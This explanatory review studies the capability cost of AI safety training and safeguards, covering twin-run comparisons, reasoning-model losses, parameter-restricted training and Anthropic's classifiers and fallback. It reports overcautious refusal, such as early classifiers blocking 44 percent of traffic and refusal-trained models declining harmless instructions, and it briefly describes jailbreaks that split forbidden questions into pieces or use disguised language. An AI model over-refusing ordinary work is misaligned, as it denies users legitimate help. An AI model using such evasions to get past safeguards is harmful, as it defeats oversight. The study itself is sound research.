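Twin runs start from the same model and use the same training procedure, but only one includes safety data. Comparing them is the cleanest way to measure the effect of that data. Training both is expensive, so researchers outside the big laboratories can usually afford it only for small models.

Yoon and colleagues checked their main method by training two models from the pretrained Qwen3-8B. Both were trained on 60,000 instructions in six languages. One also got 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 safety examples in English. The model without safety data won 57.9 percent of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6 percent in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The edited Qwen3-32B had won 57.4 percent in English and an average of 47.9 percent in the same four languages.

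This agreement suggests that editing did not create the pattern for Qwen3. Chinese was an exception, at 41.5 percent for the twins and 55.6 percent for the edited model. The researchers attribute this difference to heavier safety training in Chinese by Qwen's developer. They left out Korean because the small models often produced garbled text. They acknowledge that the experiment can't confirm the main finding, because Qwen3 is the only family for which the cost was lower outside English.

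In twin runs, researchers have to decide what, if anything, should replace the safety data in the unaligned model. The unaligned twin in this experiment was trained on 80,000 ordinary instructions and the safe one on 60,000, so some of the difference between them may come from the extra ordinary instructions. If the researchers had removed the safety data without replacing it, the unaligned twin would have had less training overall.

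The quality of the safety data matters too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models pretrained with safety data did about as well on general tests as models pretrained without it, and sometimes better. The paper attributes this to the high quality of its synthetic text. If so, equally well-written text on other subjects might have helped as much, and the improvement would not be due to the safety content.

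### A rival's product

Comparing a safe model with a competitor's product shows customers how much they would give up by choosing the safer one. It is also the relevant comparison for Christiano's argument about competitive pressure. But it is weak evidence about what causes the gap, because the products also differ in size, data and computation, and the competitor's model has usually had safety training too.

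Even two products from the same company can be hard to compare. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that trains models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, whereas the older method trained them to refuse. In a controlled experiment with a matched pair of models, the new method reduced clearly unsafe responses by 33 percent. Between the products o3 and GPT-5, the reduction was 50 percent. Someone who compared only the products would probably have overestimated the method's effect.

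Differences in capability between rival models are often unrelated to safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models can apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, scored 15 models separately on capability and on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol beat Kimi-K2.6 by 1.06 points on capability but was barely better at avoiding harm. Extra safety can't explain Kimi's lower capability, because Kimi wasn't any safer.

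### Unequal effort and tests that reward safety

If a team spends a week improving the prompt for its safety-trained model but runs the counterpart with a default prompt, the safe model might score 78 and the counterpart 76. The team may then report a negative tax that comes from the extra week of prompt work. The bias can also run the other way, if a safety evaluator tries very hard to get a helpful-only model to show dangerous abilities but tests the finished product only once.

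Using the same prompt for both models doesn't always make the comparison fair. A pretrained model continues text, so it may need several worked examples before it gives an answer, while a finished model may do better without them. It is fairer to give the researcher the same number of attempts to find a good prompt for each model.

Strict scoring can penalize one model for a harmless change in style. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) studied preference training, which teaches a model to favor some answers over others, though not specifically safe ones. One task was to extract details from passages written like company filings. Partway through training, the model's accuracy appeared to drop to 61.6 percent because of changes such as writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan accepted these equivalent answers, accuracy was 98.8 percent.

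Some general test suites also reward the behavior that safety training teaches. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) varied the strength of alignment and tested the models on four suites: two of general knowledge, one of mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. As the strength rose from 0 to 2, a Llama model's average score across the four suites rose by 1.3 points, but its average without TruthfulQA fell by 0.5. A Qwen model's average fell by 3.9 points with TruthfulQA and 6.7 without it, mostly because its mathematics score fell from 82.2 to 65.5.

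Sun and colleagues' average for general capability includes a test of whether a model is helpful, honest and harmless. After one round of safety training, their Llama model's average fell by 2.3 points. It would have fallen by 3.0 points if the average had left out that test.

ToolEmu's original instructions for scoring helpfulness had a similar problem, because they essentially told the scorer to judge whether the agent completed the task *safely*. Plaut removed every reference to safety from those instructions, and the new helpfulness scores had almost no correlation with the safety scores in the training data. A scoring rule can also favor the unaligned model. Yoon and colleagues told their judge not to reward refusals or moralizing, which was reasonable for harmless requests but would give misleading results for dangerous ones.

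### What a comparison should hold fixed

A safeguard added around a trained model should be tested against the same model with the safeguard turned off. For safety training, the safety-trained model and its counterpart should start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and receive the same instruction data. Researchers who can't train both models could report comparisons against two counterparts with opposite biases. Comparing against an edited model will often understate the alignment tax, and comparing against a model with extra helpfulness training will often overstate it, so the true figure is more likely to lie between the two results.

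The test conditions should also match, including the version of the test suite, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the permitted length of answers. Arithmetic precision can matter too. Yuan found that a measure of how strongly the model had learned its preferences was up to 3.4 times as large during low-precision training as when measured later at higher precision.

Numbers from different papers usually don't meet these conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, avoided comparing scores when differences in procedure changed what the scores measured. It also cites a review of 445 articles on test suites, which found that only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

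Researchers should also decide in advance how large a loss counts as negligible. Yuan set the limit at 5 points before a final experiment with eight training runs from the same checkpoint. A task passed only if its 90 percent confidence intervals across training runs and across test questions both lay entirely within that limit. The extraction task passed with an average loss of 0.55 points, while a task that required choosing one of five labels failed with a loss of 30 points. Performance on a third task, writing structured commands for a tool, fell by an average of 3.52 points, but the interval across test questions extended past the limit, so Yuan could not claim that training had preserved the ability.

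## How much capability does safety training cost?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the capability lost to safety training ranged from nothing measurable to more than 50 points on a single test suite. The largest losses came from training every parameter of a small model on only refusals. Models trained with methods meant to protect their other abilities usually lost a few points at most, though rarely on every task. In most of these experiments, researchers gave another round of safety training to a model that could already follow instructions or reason, then compared the result with the starting model.

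### Results before 2025

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that training InstructGPT on human preferences lowered its scores below GPT-3's on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They recovered part of the loss by mixing GPT-3's original task, predicting ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning. The model trained this way beat GPT-3 on a test of common sense but still did worse on translation and two reading comprehension tests.

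Researchers at Anthropic found that the loss of capability depended on the size of the model. Askell and colleagues (2021) gave their models a long prompt of example conversations to make them act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt lowered small models' scores on other tests, but the largest models lost little. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports results for models with up to 52 billion parameters trained on human preferences. Small models got worse on many tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it did.

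This is the best-known finding of a negative tax, but it is weak evidence that making a model harmless makes it more capable. The comparison was with a pretrained model, and the large models' advantage disappeared when both versions were given worked examples. Most of the gain therefore probably came from learning to answer questions.

Lin and colleagues (2024) compared ways of recovering the abilities that models lose when they are trained on human feedback. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the losses affected translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging the models from before and after the training worked best. In the simplest kind of merging, each weight becomes (1 − *a*) × old weight + *a* × new weight, where *a* is between 0 and 1. A merged model recovers some of the old model's ability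 but can also recover some of its unsafe behavior.

### Reasoning models

Some of the largest capability losses occurred in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason. That training had made it much better at mathematics and science, but also much more willing to answer harmful questions, so it needed safety training again.

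Huang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they made, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. In SafeChain, the response contains a long chain of reasoning about the question. The table gives percentage scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a set of 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500).

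| Version of the model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training had raised the model's average score by 22.6 points. SafeChain removed 7.1 of those points, about a third. DirectRefusal removed the whole gain and another 8.3 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than before reasoning training.

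Two other reasoning models built from the same base also lost about 15 points each on GPQA after DirectRefusal. SafeChain's effects varied more. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point, but it still gave harmful answers to 42 percent of harmful questions, down from 51 percent. The third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points and became no safer, with its rate of harmful answers going from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

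Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's responses, which therefore resembled the trained model's own writing. Their results also contradict the SafeChain paper's claim that training on the dataset improved reasoning on some tests.

The experiment can't separate the effect of learning to refuse from that of learning to think less. Five passes over examples that all contain the same short line of thought might teach a model to cut its reasoning short on mathematics problems too. Researchers could check this by training another copy on harmless questions with equally short reasoning. If that copy lost as much ability, learning to refuse would not explain the loss.

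*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several attempts to reduce the loss. One group found a better trade-off with shorter reasoning in the safety examples, and another froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. The first result need not conflict with DirectRefusal's poor performance, because short reasoning can still respond to the question, whereas DirectRefusal repeats a fixed text.

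Like Huang and colleagues, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, but it counts any improvement as a tax of zero. Random variation can therefore produce an apparent tax. If a safety method has no real effect and two scores happen to change by +2 and −2 points, the average change is zero, but the average tax is 1 point.

### Changing fewer parameters

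A model might lose less capability if safety training changes less of it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, where *B* has only a few columns and *A* only a few rows. A full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can change about 16.8 million numbers independently. A rank-8 correction, in which *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, is computed from only 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many.

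Mou and colleagues trained three models that could already follow instructions, using safety data made up of 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into a harmful answer) paired with safe responses. They trained one version of each model on the safety data alone, changing all of its parameters, and another on the same data mixed with 12,000 ordinary examples. For a third version, they trained a low-rank correction on the safety data alone. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on one safety test and the scores on general knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice test), mathematics and programming.

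| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| All parameters, safety data | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| All parameters, mixed data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 79.9 |
| Low-rank, safety data | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| All parameters, safety data | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
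| All parameters, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
| Low-rank, safety data | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| All parameters, safety data | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| All parameters, mixed data | 29.4 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 39.9 |
| Low-rank, safety data | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 40.2 |

The low-rank version did best overall, though Mistral still lost 3.4 points on general knowledge. Adding ordinary examples to full training protected Llama and Mistral from the worst losses but made all three models much easier to jailbreak. Mou and colleagues tried several kinds and amounts of ordinary data and kept finding the same trade-off.

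Llama's general knowledge score fell from 54.5 to 9.3, but the model probably still knew most of the answers. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. A model that scores 9 percent must often be failing to choose an option at all. Mou and colleagues read some of the responses and found that the models frequently refused harmless instructions. Llama's programming score fell by only 2 points. The model is still useless to someone who wants an answer, but its developer needs to correct its refusals rather than restore lost knowledge.

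The mixed data seems to have raised Llama's general knowledge score by 9 points. However, Mou and colleagues reported a baseline of 54.5 for the original model, while Sun and colleagues measured the same model at 71.1 on the same test. The lower baseline probably underestimates what the model knew, perhaps because the scorer could not parse some of its answers. The ordinary examples may then have taught the model to answer in a format the scorer could parse.

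Capability losses can also build up when a developer repeats safety training as people discover new attacks. Mou and colleagues divided their jailbreaks into three groups and trained on one group after another. With full-parameter preference training, Llama lost 1.6 points on general knowledge in the first two rounds and another 8.2 in the third. With low-rank training on refusals, it lost only 0.8 points over all three rounds and also resisted more jailbreaks. The two methods differ in both the kind of training and the number of parameters trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

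Mou and colleagues explain their results geometrically. They found that low-rank safety corrections mostly point in directions that the original weights use little, which reduces interference between the two. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) challenges the broader idea that safety has its own directions. However, it compares safety updates with later updates for other tasks, not with the original weights, so both findings could be correct.

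### Choosing the direction of an update

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule that directly stops an update from affecting general abilities, which low-rank training doesn't do. Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks through a model and recorded the inputs that reached each layer. If the columns of a matrix *K* are those inputs and *W* is the layer's weight matrix, the layer outputs *WK*. The rule allows only changes Δ to *W* for which Δ*K* = 0. The layer then gives the same output as before on all the recorded inputs, because (*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*.

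This leaves room to learn. Suppose a layer outputs *ax* + *by*, and *y* is zero on every general task. Safety training can then change *b* without affecting those tasks, and the layer will respond differently to any harmful request that makes *y* larger than zero. Real inputs have at least a small component in almost every direction, so Niu and colleagues count a direction as free if inputs from the general tasks have very little component in it. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers other tasks only as far as their inputs resemble the recorded ones.

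Niu and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning, with another model judging whether each response was safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attacks that succeeded on one safety test fell from 13.8 to 0.5 percent, while none of seven capability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. Llama3-8B lost more capability, with its largest drop in instruction following, from 96.2 to 93.2. They report their largest loss as 2.67 percent, slightly less than the 2.92 points in their results.

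This method largely preserved mathematics and programming ability, while some competing methods did not. One of them lowered Qwen's score on competition mathematics from 74.8 to 44.6 and another lowered it to 37.2, although both lowered its programming score by only about 2 points. The new method also made each training step only 5 to 8 percent longer than in the same training without the restriction.

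When Niu and colleagues removed the restriction, the model became safe but lost much of its general ability. Adding a standard penalty for drifting from the original model prevented most of that loss but made the model much less safe. Recording more general examples had a similar but smaller effect. As the number rose from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more ability but became less safe, because fewer directions remained free for safety training. If safety and general ability sometimes need the same directions, a developer who uses this method has to decide how much of each to give up.

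Sun and colleagues' projection method protects far fewer directions. They use two small sets of examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and calculate which change to the model's parameters would affect performance on each set most. This gives two directions in the space of all the parameters. If the columns of *U* are these directions, adjusted to be perpendicular and of length 1, and *g* is the safety update, the method uses

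*g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*)

in place of *g*. The subtraction removes the part of the update that lies along the two directions. This protects performance on the examples only while the changes are small, so Sun and colleagues recalculate the directions during training.

They compared the projection with other remedies after two rounds of training, first on safe example responses and then on preferences. Higher scores are better in every column of the table.

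| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | Qwen2.5-7B, refusing harm | Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | Llama-3.1-8B, refusing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 44.8 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary safety training | 51.9 | 95.5 | 43.3 | 99.9 |
| Averaged with original weights | 60.4 | 73.4 | 62.1 | 83.3 |
| General data mixed in | 56.9 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 75.7 |
| Low-rank updates | 29.4 | 100.0 | 16.8 | 99.9 |
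| Projection | 64.0 | 97.1 | 57.7 | 94.5 |

The projection recovered 97 percent of the instruction following that Qwen had lost and 60 percent of what Llama had lost. Averaging recovered 78 percent for Llama but reduced safety more than the projection did. For Qwen, averaging erased nearly half of the improvement in refusing harmful requests. Mixing in general data did worse than averaging on both measures for both models.

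Low-rank training did worst at instruction following, which conflicts with Mou and colleagues' advice to use it. The tests may explain part of the difference, because Mou and colleagues did not use this instruction-following test. Sun and colleagues also used different safety data and trained in two stages. But low-rank training lost more than full training even after the first stage, when Qwen scored 51.4 with low-rank updates and 57.3 with full ones. Training settings may also matter. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* reports that LoRA needed a higher learning rate (larger steps) than full training, and that raising the rate too far damaged the model's language.

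Projection protects only the abilities a developer thinks to include, and others can still get worse. When Sun and colleagues protected only truthfulness during preference training, Qwen did better at recalling facts than after ordinary safety training, but worse at following instructions. Protecting instruction following as well helped with both. After the two rounds in the table, Qwen's general knowledge score was 70.6 with the projection and 72.1 without it, down from 73.5 originally.

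### Safety during pretraining

A developer can also try to shape a model's behavior before fine-tuning begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 1 percent of the training text consisted of added synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well.

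Tice and colleagues then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of imaginary situations. Before any fine-tuning, the model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time without the extra documents and 9 percent of the time with them. After all the models received identical fine-tuning, and when a prompt asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 percent without the documents and 9 percent with them.

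The model without the extra documents also served as the unaligned counterpart for measuring capability. After fine-tuning, it averaged 49 percent on seven tests, compared with 45 percent for the model that saw the documents throughout training. The drop was larger on easy science questions (from 85 to 74 percent) and physical common sense (from 66 to 55 percent), but instruction following did not change.

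Adding the documents only near the end reduced the average loss to 2 points. The latest version used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, roughly a tenth as much as the full version. Without the special prompt, its fine-tuned model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, close to the full version's 13.2 percent. The general knowledge score fell from 53 to 51 in the full version, which Tice and colleagues fairly describe as largely unaffected, but it fell to 47 in both versions that received the documents late.

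These losses may have little to do with alignment. The original training text came from a dataset whose creators had tuned it for high scores on several of the same tests, so almost any added text might lower those scores. A comparison with a model given the same amount of synthetic text about another subject would help to settle this. Tice and colleagues ran each version only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced graphics processor. They therefore could not measure how much the scores vary by chance, and a difference of 2 points might be within that variation.

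### Why losses vary between tasks

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* varies the strength of a model's alignment and shows that one kind of training can affect different tasks in different ways. At strength 0, the model has learned to hold conversations but has had no preference training. Strength 1 applies all of the preference training, which used data that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Strength 2 doubles the change that preference training makes to the scores the model uses to choose its next word. Because the training data covered more than safety, the results show the cost of general preference training, not of safety data alone. Strength 1 is closer than strength 2 to what a developer would normally release.

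| Model | Strength | School mathematics | General knowledge | Avoiding misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 72.7 | 70.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0 | 57.0 | 59.8 | 54.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 61.1 |

At full strength, Qwen lost 9.5 points in mathematics but only 1 point in general knowledge. Mathematics scores also fell more than knowledge scores when Mou and colleagues trained all of Qwen's parameters. One plausible reason is that mathematics problems take many steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will solve a 20-step problem about 82 percent of the time. If training lowers its accuracy per step to 98 percent, it will solve the problem only about 67 percent of the time.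 On a one-step question, the same change would lower its accuracy by just 1 point.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same preference data raised Llama's mathematics score by 3.6 points at full strength. Qwen started 25 points higher, so it may have had more mathematical skill to lose.

Preference training also made Qwen worse at answering follow-up questions. Its score for first answers rose from 7.4 to 8.2 out of 10, but its score for second answers fell from 7.0 to 6.7 at full strength and to 5.6 at double strength. In one example, a model correctly solved a puzzle about colored cars parked in a row. When the user then asked for the car colors in order from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and wrote about which colors are popular.

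The paper attributes this loss to the preference data, which contained only single questions and answers. That explanation is incomplete, because the score for second answers rose to 7.8 when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters on the same data. The loss appeared only when they trained a single added layer, so the training method must have contributed to it.

Safety training also affects some users more than others, as Yoon and colleagues found when they compared languages. A developer who reports a single average across tasks and users may therefore miss most of the people for whom the model became less capable.

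### Training settings and model size

The same method can produce very different capability losses with different settings. *Flexible Realignment* trained all of Qwen2.5-7B's parameters on preference data at two learning rates. The model scored 8.45 out of 10 in conversation at the lower rate and 4.56 at a rate ten times higher. Unequal effort in choosing settings can therefore bias a comparison, just as unequal work on prompts can.

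Methods also differ in how much safer they make models. Mou and colleagues found that training on example refusals generally made models safer than preference training did, but reduced their ability more. The same was true of DirectRefusal compared with SafeChain.

Differences in settings and in safety make it hard to tell how capability loss depends on a model's size. Sun and colleagues gave ordinary safety training to three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows how many points each model lost in instruction following and gained in refusing harmful requests.

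| Parameters | Lost after training on examples | Gained in refusals | Lost after preference training | Gained in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.4 | 48.1 | 6.5 | 36.3 |
| 3 billion | 3.3 | 26.1 | 2.2 | 16.7 |
| 7 billion | 7.0 | 45.7 | 1.1 | 18.8 |

Larger models lost less after preference training, as the early Anthropic results would suggest, but the largest model lost the most after training on examples. The 3-billion-parameter model lost the least after training on examples, but its refusals also improved the least, so it may have kept more ability because the training changed its behavior less. The comparison changes somewhat when losses are measured relative to starting scores. The smallest model started at only 22.6, so its loss of 5.4 points was almost a quarter of its ability to follow instructions, compared with about a ninth for the largest.

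### From small open models to frontier systems

The largest model in these recent experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have 7 or 8 billion. Tice and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. Bai and colleagues' results give some reason to expect smaller capability losses in larger models. However, their largest model had 52 billion parameters and they used a pretrained model for comparison, so extending the trend to a 2026 frontier system would be a guess.

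Frontier developers also train their models differently from Huang and colleagues, who finish all the reasoning training first and then train only on safety examples. Nothing in that second stage maintains the model's reasoning skills. Huang and colleagues call this procedure a simplified version of how DeepSeek produced its R1 model. DeepSeek's report describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining reasoning. If a developer kept rewarding correct mathematics during safety training, the model would probably lose far less than the 31 points lost with DirectRefusal.

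The collapse of Llama and Mistral after training only on refusals is weak evidence about commercial models. A developer would quickly notice that its assistant was refusing ordinary questions, and would change the data before releasing it. The collapse does show that a model can learn to refuse too broadly, and the usual tests could miss a milder version of this problem.

Other differences could make safety training reduce capability more at the frontier. Qwen was still vulnerable to 7.8 percent of jailbreaks after low-rank training. That might be acceptable for a model that can do little damage, but not for one that could help someone build a weapon. Full training reduced the rate to nearly zero but lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 10.8 points. Llama reached 0.5 percent with almost no loss, so a large loss isn't inevitable. However, an experiment that stops at moderate safety doesn't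 show how much capability a developer would lose by going further.

Frontier models also do longer tasks than those in these experiments, which are mostly single questions and short conversations. Tice and colleagues say their models could not use tools or reason over long contexts well enough for more realistic tests. Plaut did test agents with simulated tools, but mainly to see whether safety survives later training for helpfulness. Small capability losses could matter much more in long tasks, where mistakes can accumulate over hundreds of steps, as they do in mathematics problems.

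## What do safeguards and monitoring cost once a model is trained?

A safeguard such as a filter on dangerous requests doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still do everything it could before. But users may get less from it, because the safeguard may block a legitimate request, hand it to a weaker model, or use computation that somebody has to pay for. A developer who tests the model with its safeguards off will miss all of these losses.

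Developers can get a well-matched system for comparison just by switching the safeguard off. People outside the company usually can't, so most of the available figures come from the developers.

### Filters on questions and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built around its Claude models. One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as Claude writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples that a helpful-only model had written from a "constitution", a list of kinds of content that are permitted, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, or forbidden, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

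How much the classifiers disrupt ordinary use depends heavily on how cautious they are. An early version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people competing for prizes, but it also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then added many more examples of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. A version aimed at chemical weapons blocked over 95 percent of a set of new jailbreaks, compared with 14 percent for Claude alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

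Refusals would have increased more if the classifiers had covered more subjects. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the resulting classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If 1 percent of conversations were about chemistry and every extra refusal fell on those, a rise of 0.38 points would mean refusing 38 percent of them. (This is an invented extreme, but it shows how a small average could make a product nearly useless to one profession.)

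Anthropic has since greatly reduced the compute its classifiers need. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first dealt with attackers who split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces or told the model to answer in disguised language. They replaced the old pair of classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. The new classifier was harder to fool but took 50 percent more compute to run.

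To reduce the cost, they had a cheap classifier read everything and pass suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a fraction *f* of exchanges gets passed on, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

At first *c*₁ was about a third of *c*₂ and *f* was about 10 percent, so the average computation was about 0.43*c*₂. The first classifier used more than three-quarters of that. The final system replaces it with a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude has already calculated while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. With *c*₁ close to zero and *f* at 5.5 percent, the average drops to about 0.055*c*₂, an eighth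 of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction they report.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refused queries (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

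The final system costs 3.5 percent as much as the previous classifiers did, not 3.5 percent of the cost of running Claude. If the previous classifiers still added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude, the new system would add about 0.8 percent. This is a rough estimate because both the classifiers and the models they protect have changed.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they compare it with the 0.38 percent from 2025. But they also report 0.073 percent for the previous generation, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. These rates include correct refusals, so the final system may have wrongly blocked fewer than 1 in 2,000 queries.

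The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also limited, because it depends on testers finding one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were as vulnerable as the last generation, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. Anthropic therefore probably reduced the cost without giving up any safety.

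A safeguard can also make a model less useful to attackers who get past it, because the disguises they use to do so can reduce the model's accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer graduate-level science questions while using two of these disguises. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. A better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

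### One model as Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of the same model (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of that card, also describes them as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable.

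The two versions have the same weights, so a difference between their scores comes from the extra safeguards, not from size or training data. The difference doesn't include any capability lost to safety training, because both versions have had that training. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* separates the effects of safeguards and safety training by distinguishing a classifier's block from a refusal by the model itself.

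When Fable's classifiers block a request, a less capable Claude model can answer instead, which Anthropic calls *fallback*. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that analyzed the June system card, reports that Fable 5 scored very slightly below Mythos 5 on almost every programming test, and that the card attributes the gap to fallback. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, 20.9 percent of Fable's trials triggered a safety refusal and continued with Claude Opus 4.8.

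A fifth of the trials can trigger the safeguard without lowering the score much, as long as the substitute is good. If *f* is the fraction of trials that switch models, *m* is Mythos's success rate on those trials, and *s* is the success rate after switching, then

gap = *f* × (*m* − *s*)

With *f* at 20.9 percent, Fable could in principle fall 20.9 points behind Mythos. But if Mythos would have completed 80 percent of the affected trials and Opus 4.8 completed 70 percent (both rates are invented), the gap would be only 2.1 points. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the safeguards rarely interfere. The gap may also shrink when Anthropic improves the weaker model, even if the classifiers block as many requests as before.

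When a ranking lists a model "with fallback", a substitute model may have completed some of the tasks that count toward its score. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, about 5 points above the best model from any other developer. It ran Fable at maximum effort, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8 percent of the tasks according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, but the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions reports 2 percent.

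Evaluators who used Fable through Anthropic's programming interface could instead count each blocked task as a failure, which could affect the ranking. If the index were a simple average of tasks scored from 0 to 100, failing 8 percent of them would lower the score by up to 8 points, more than Fable's lead. The article distinguishes a "pure" evaluation, which tries to measure Fable without help from Opus 4.8, from a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. The practical score is more useful to a customer, but it can be a very poor measure of the underlying model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a version of the same article, includes a chart showing fallback on 100 percent of the tasks in ProgramBench, so even a high score on that test would have revealed little about Fable.

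Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 publicly, so independent evaluators couldn't test it, and the comparison between the two versions depends on Anthropic's own scores. Anthropic also estimates that fallback occurs in fewer than 5 percent of users' sessions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. This is consistent with the much higher rate on Terminal-Bench, since ordinary users ask for help with many things unrelated to the forbidden subjects.

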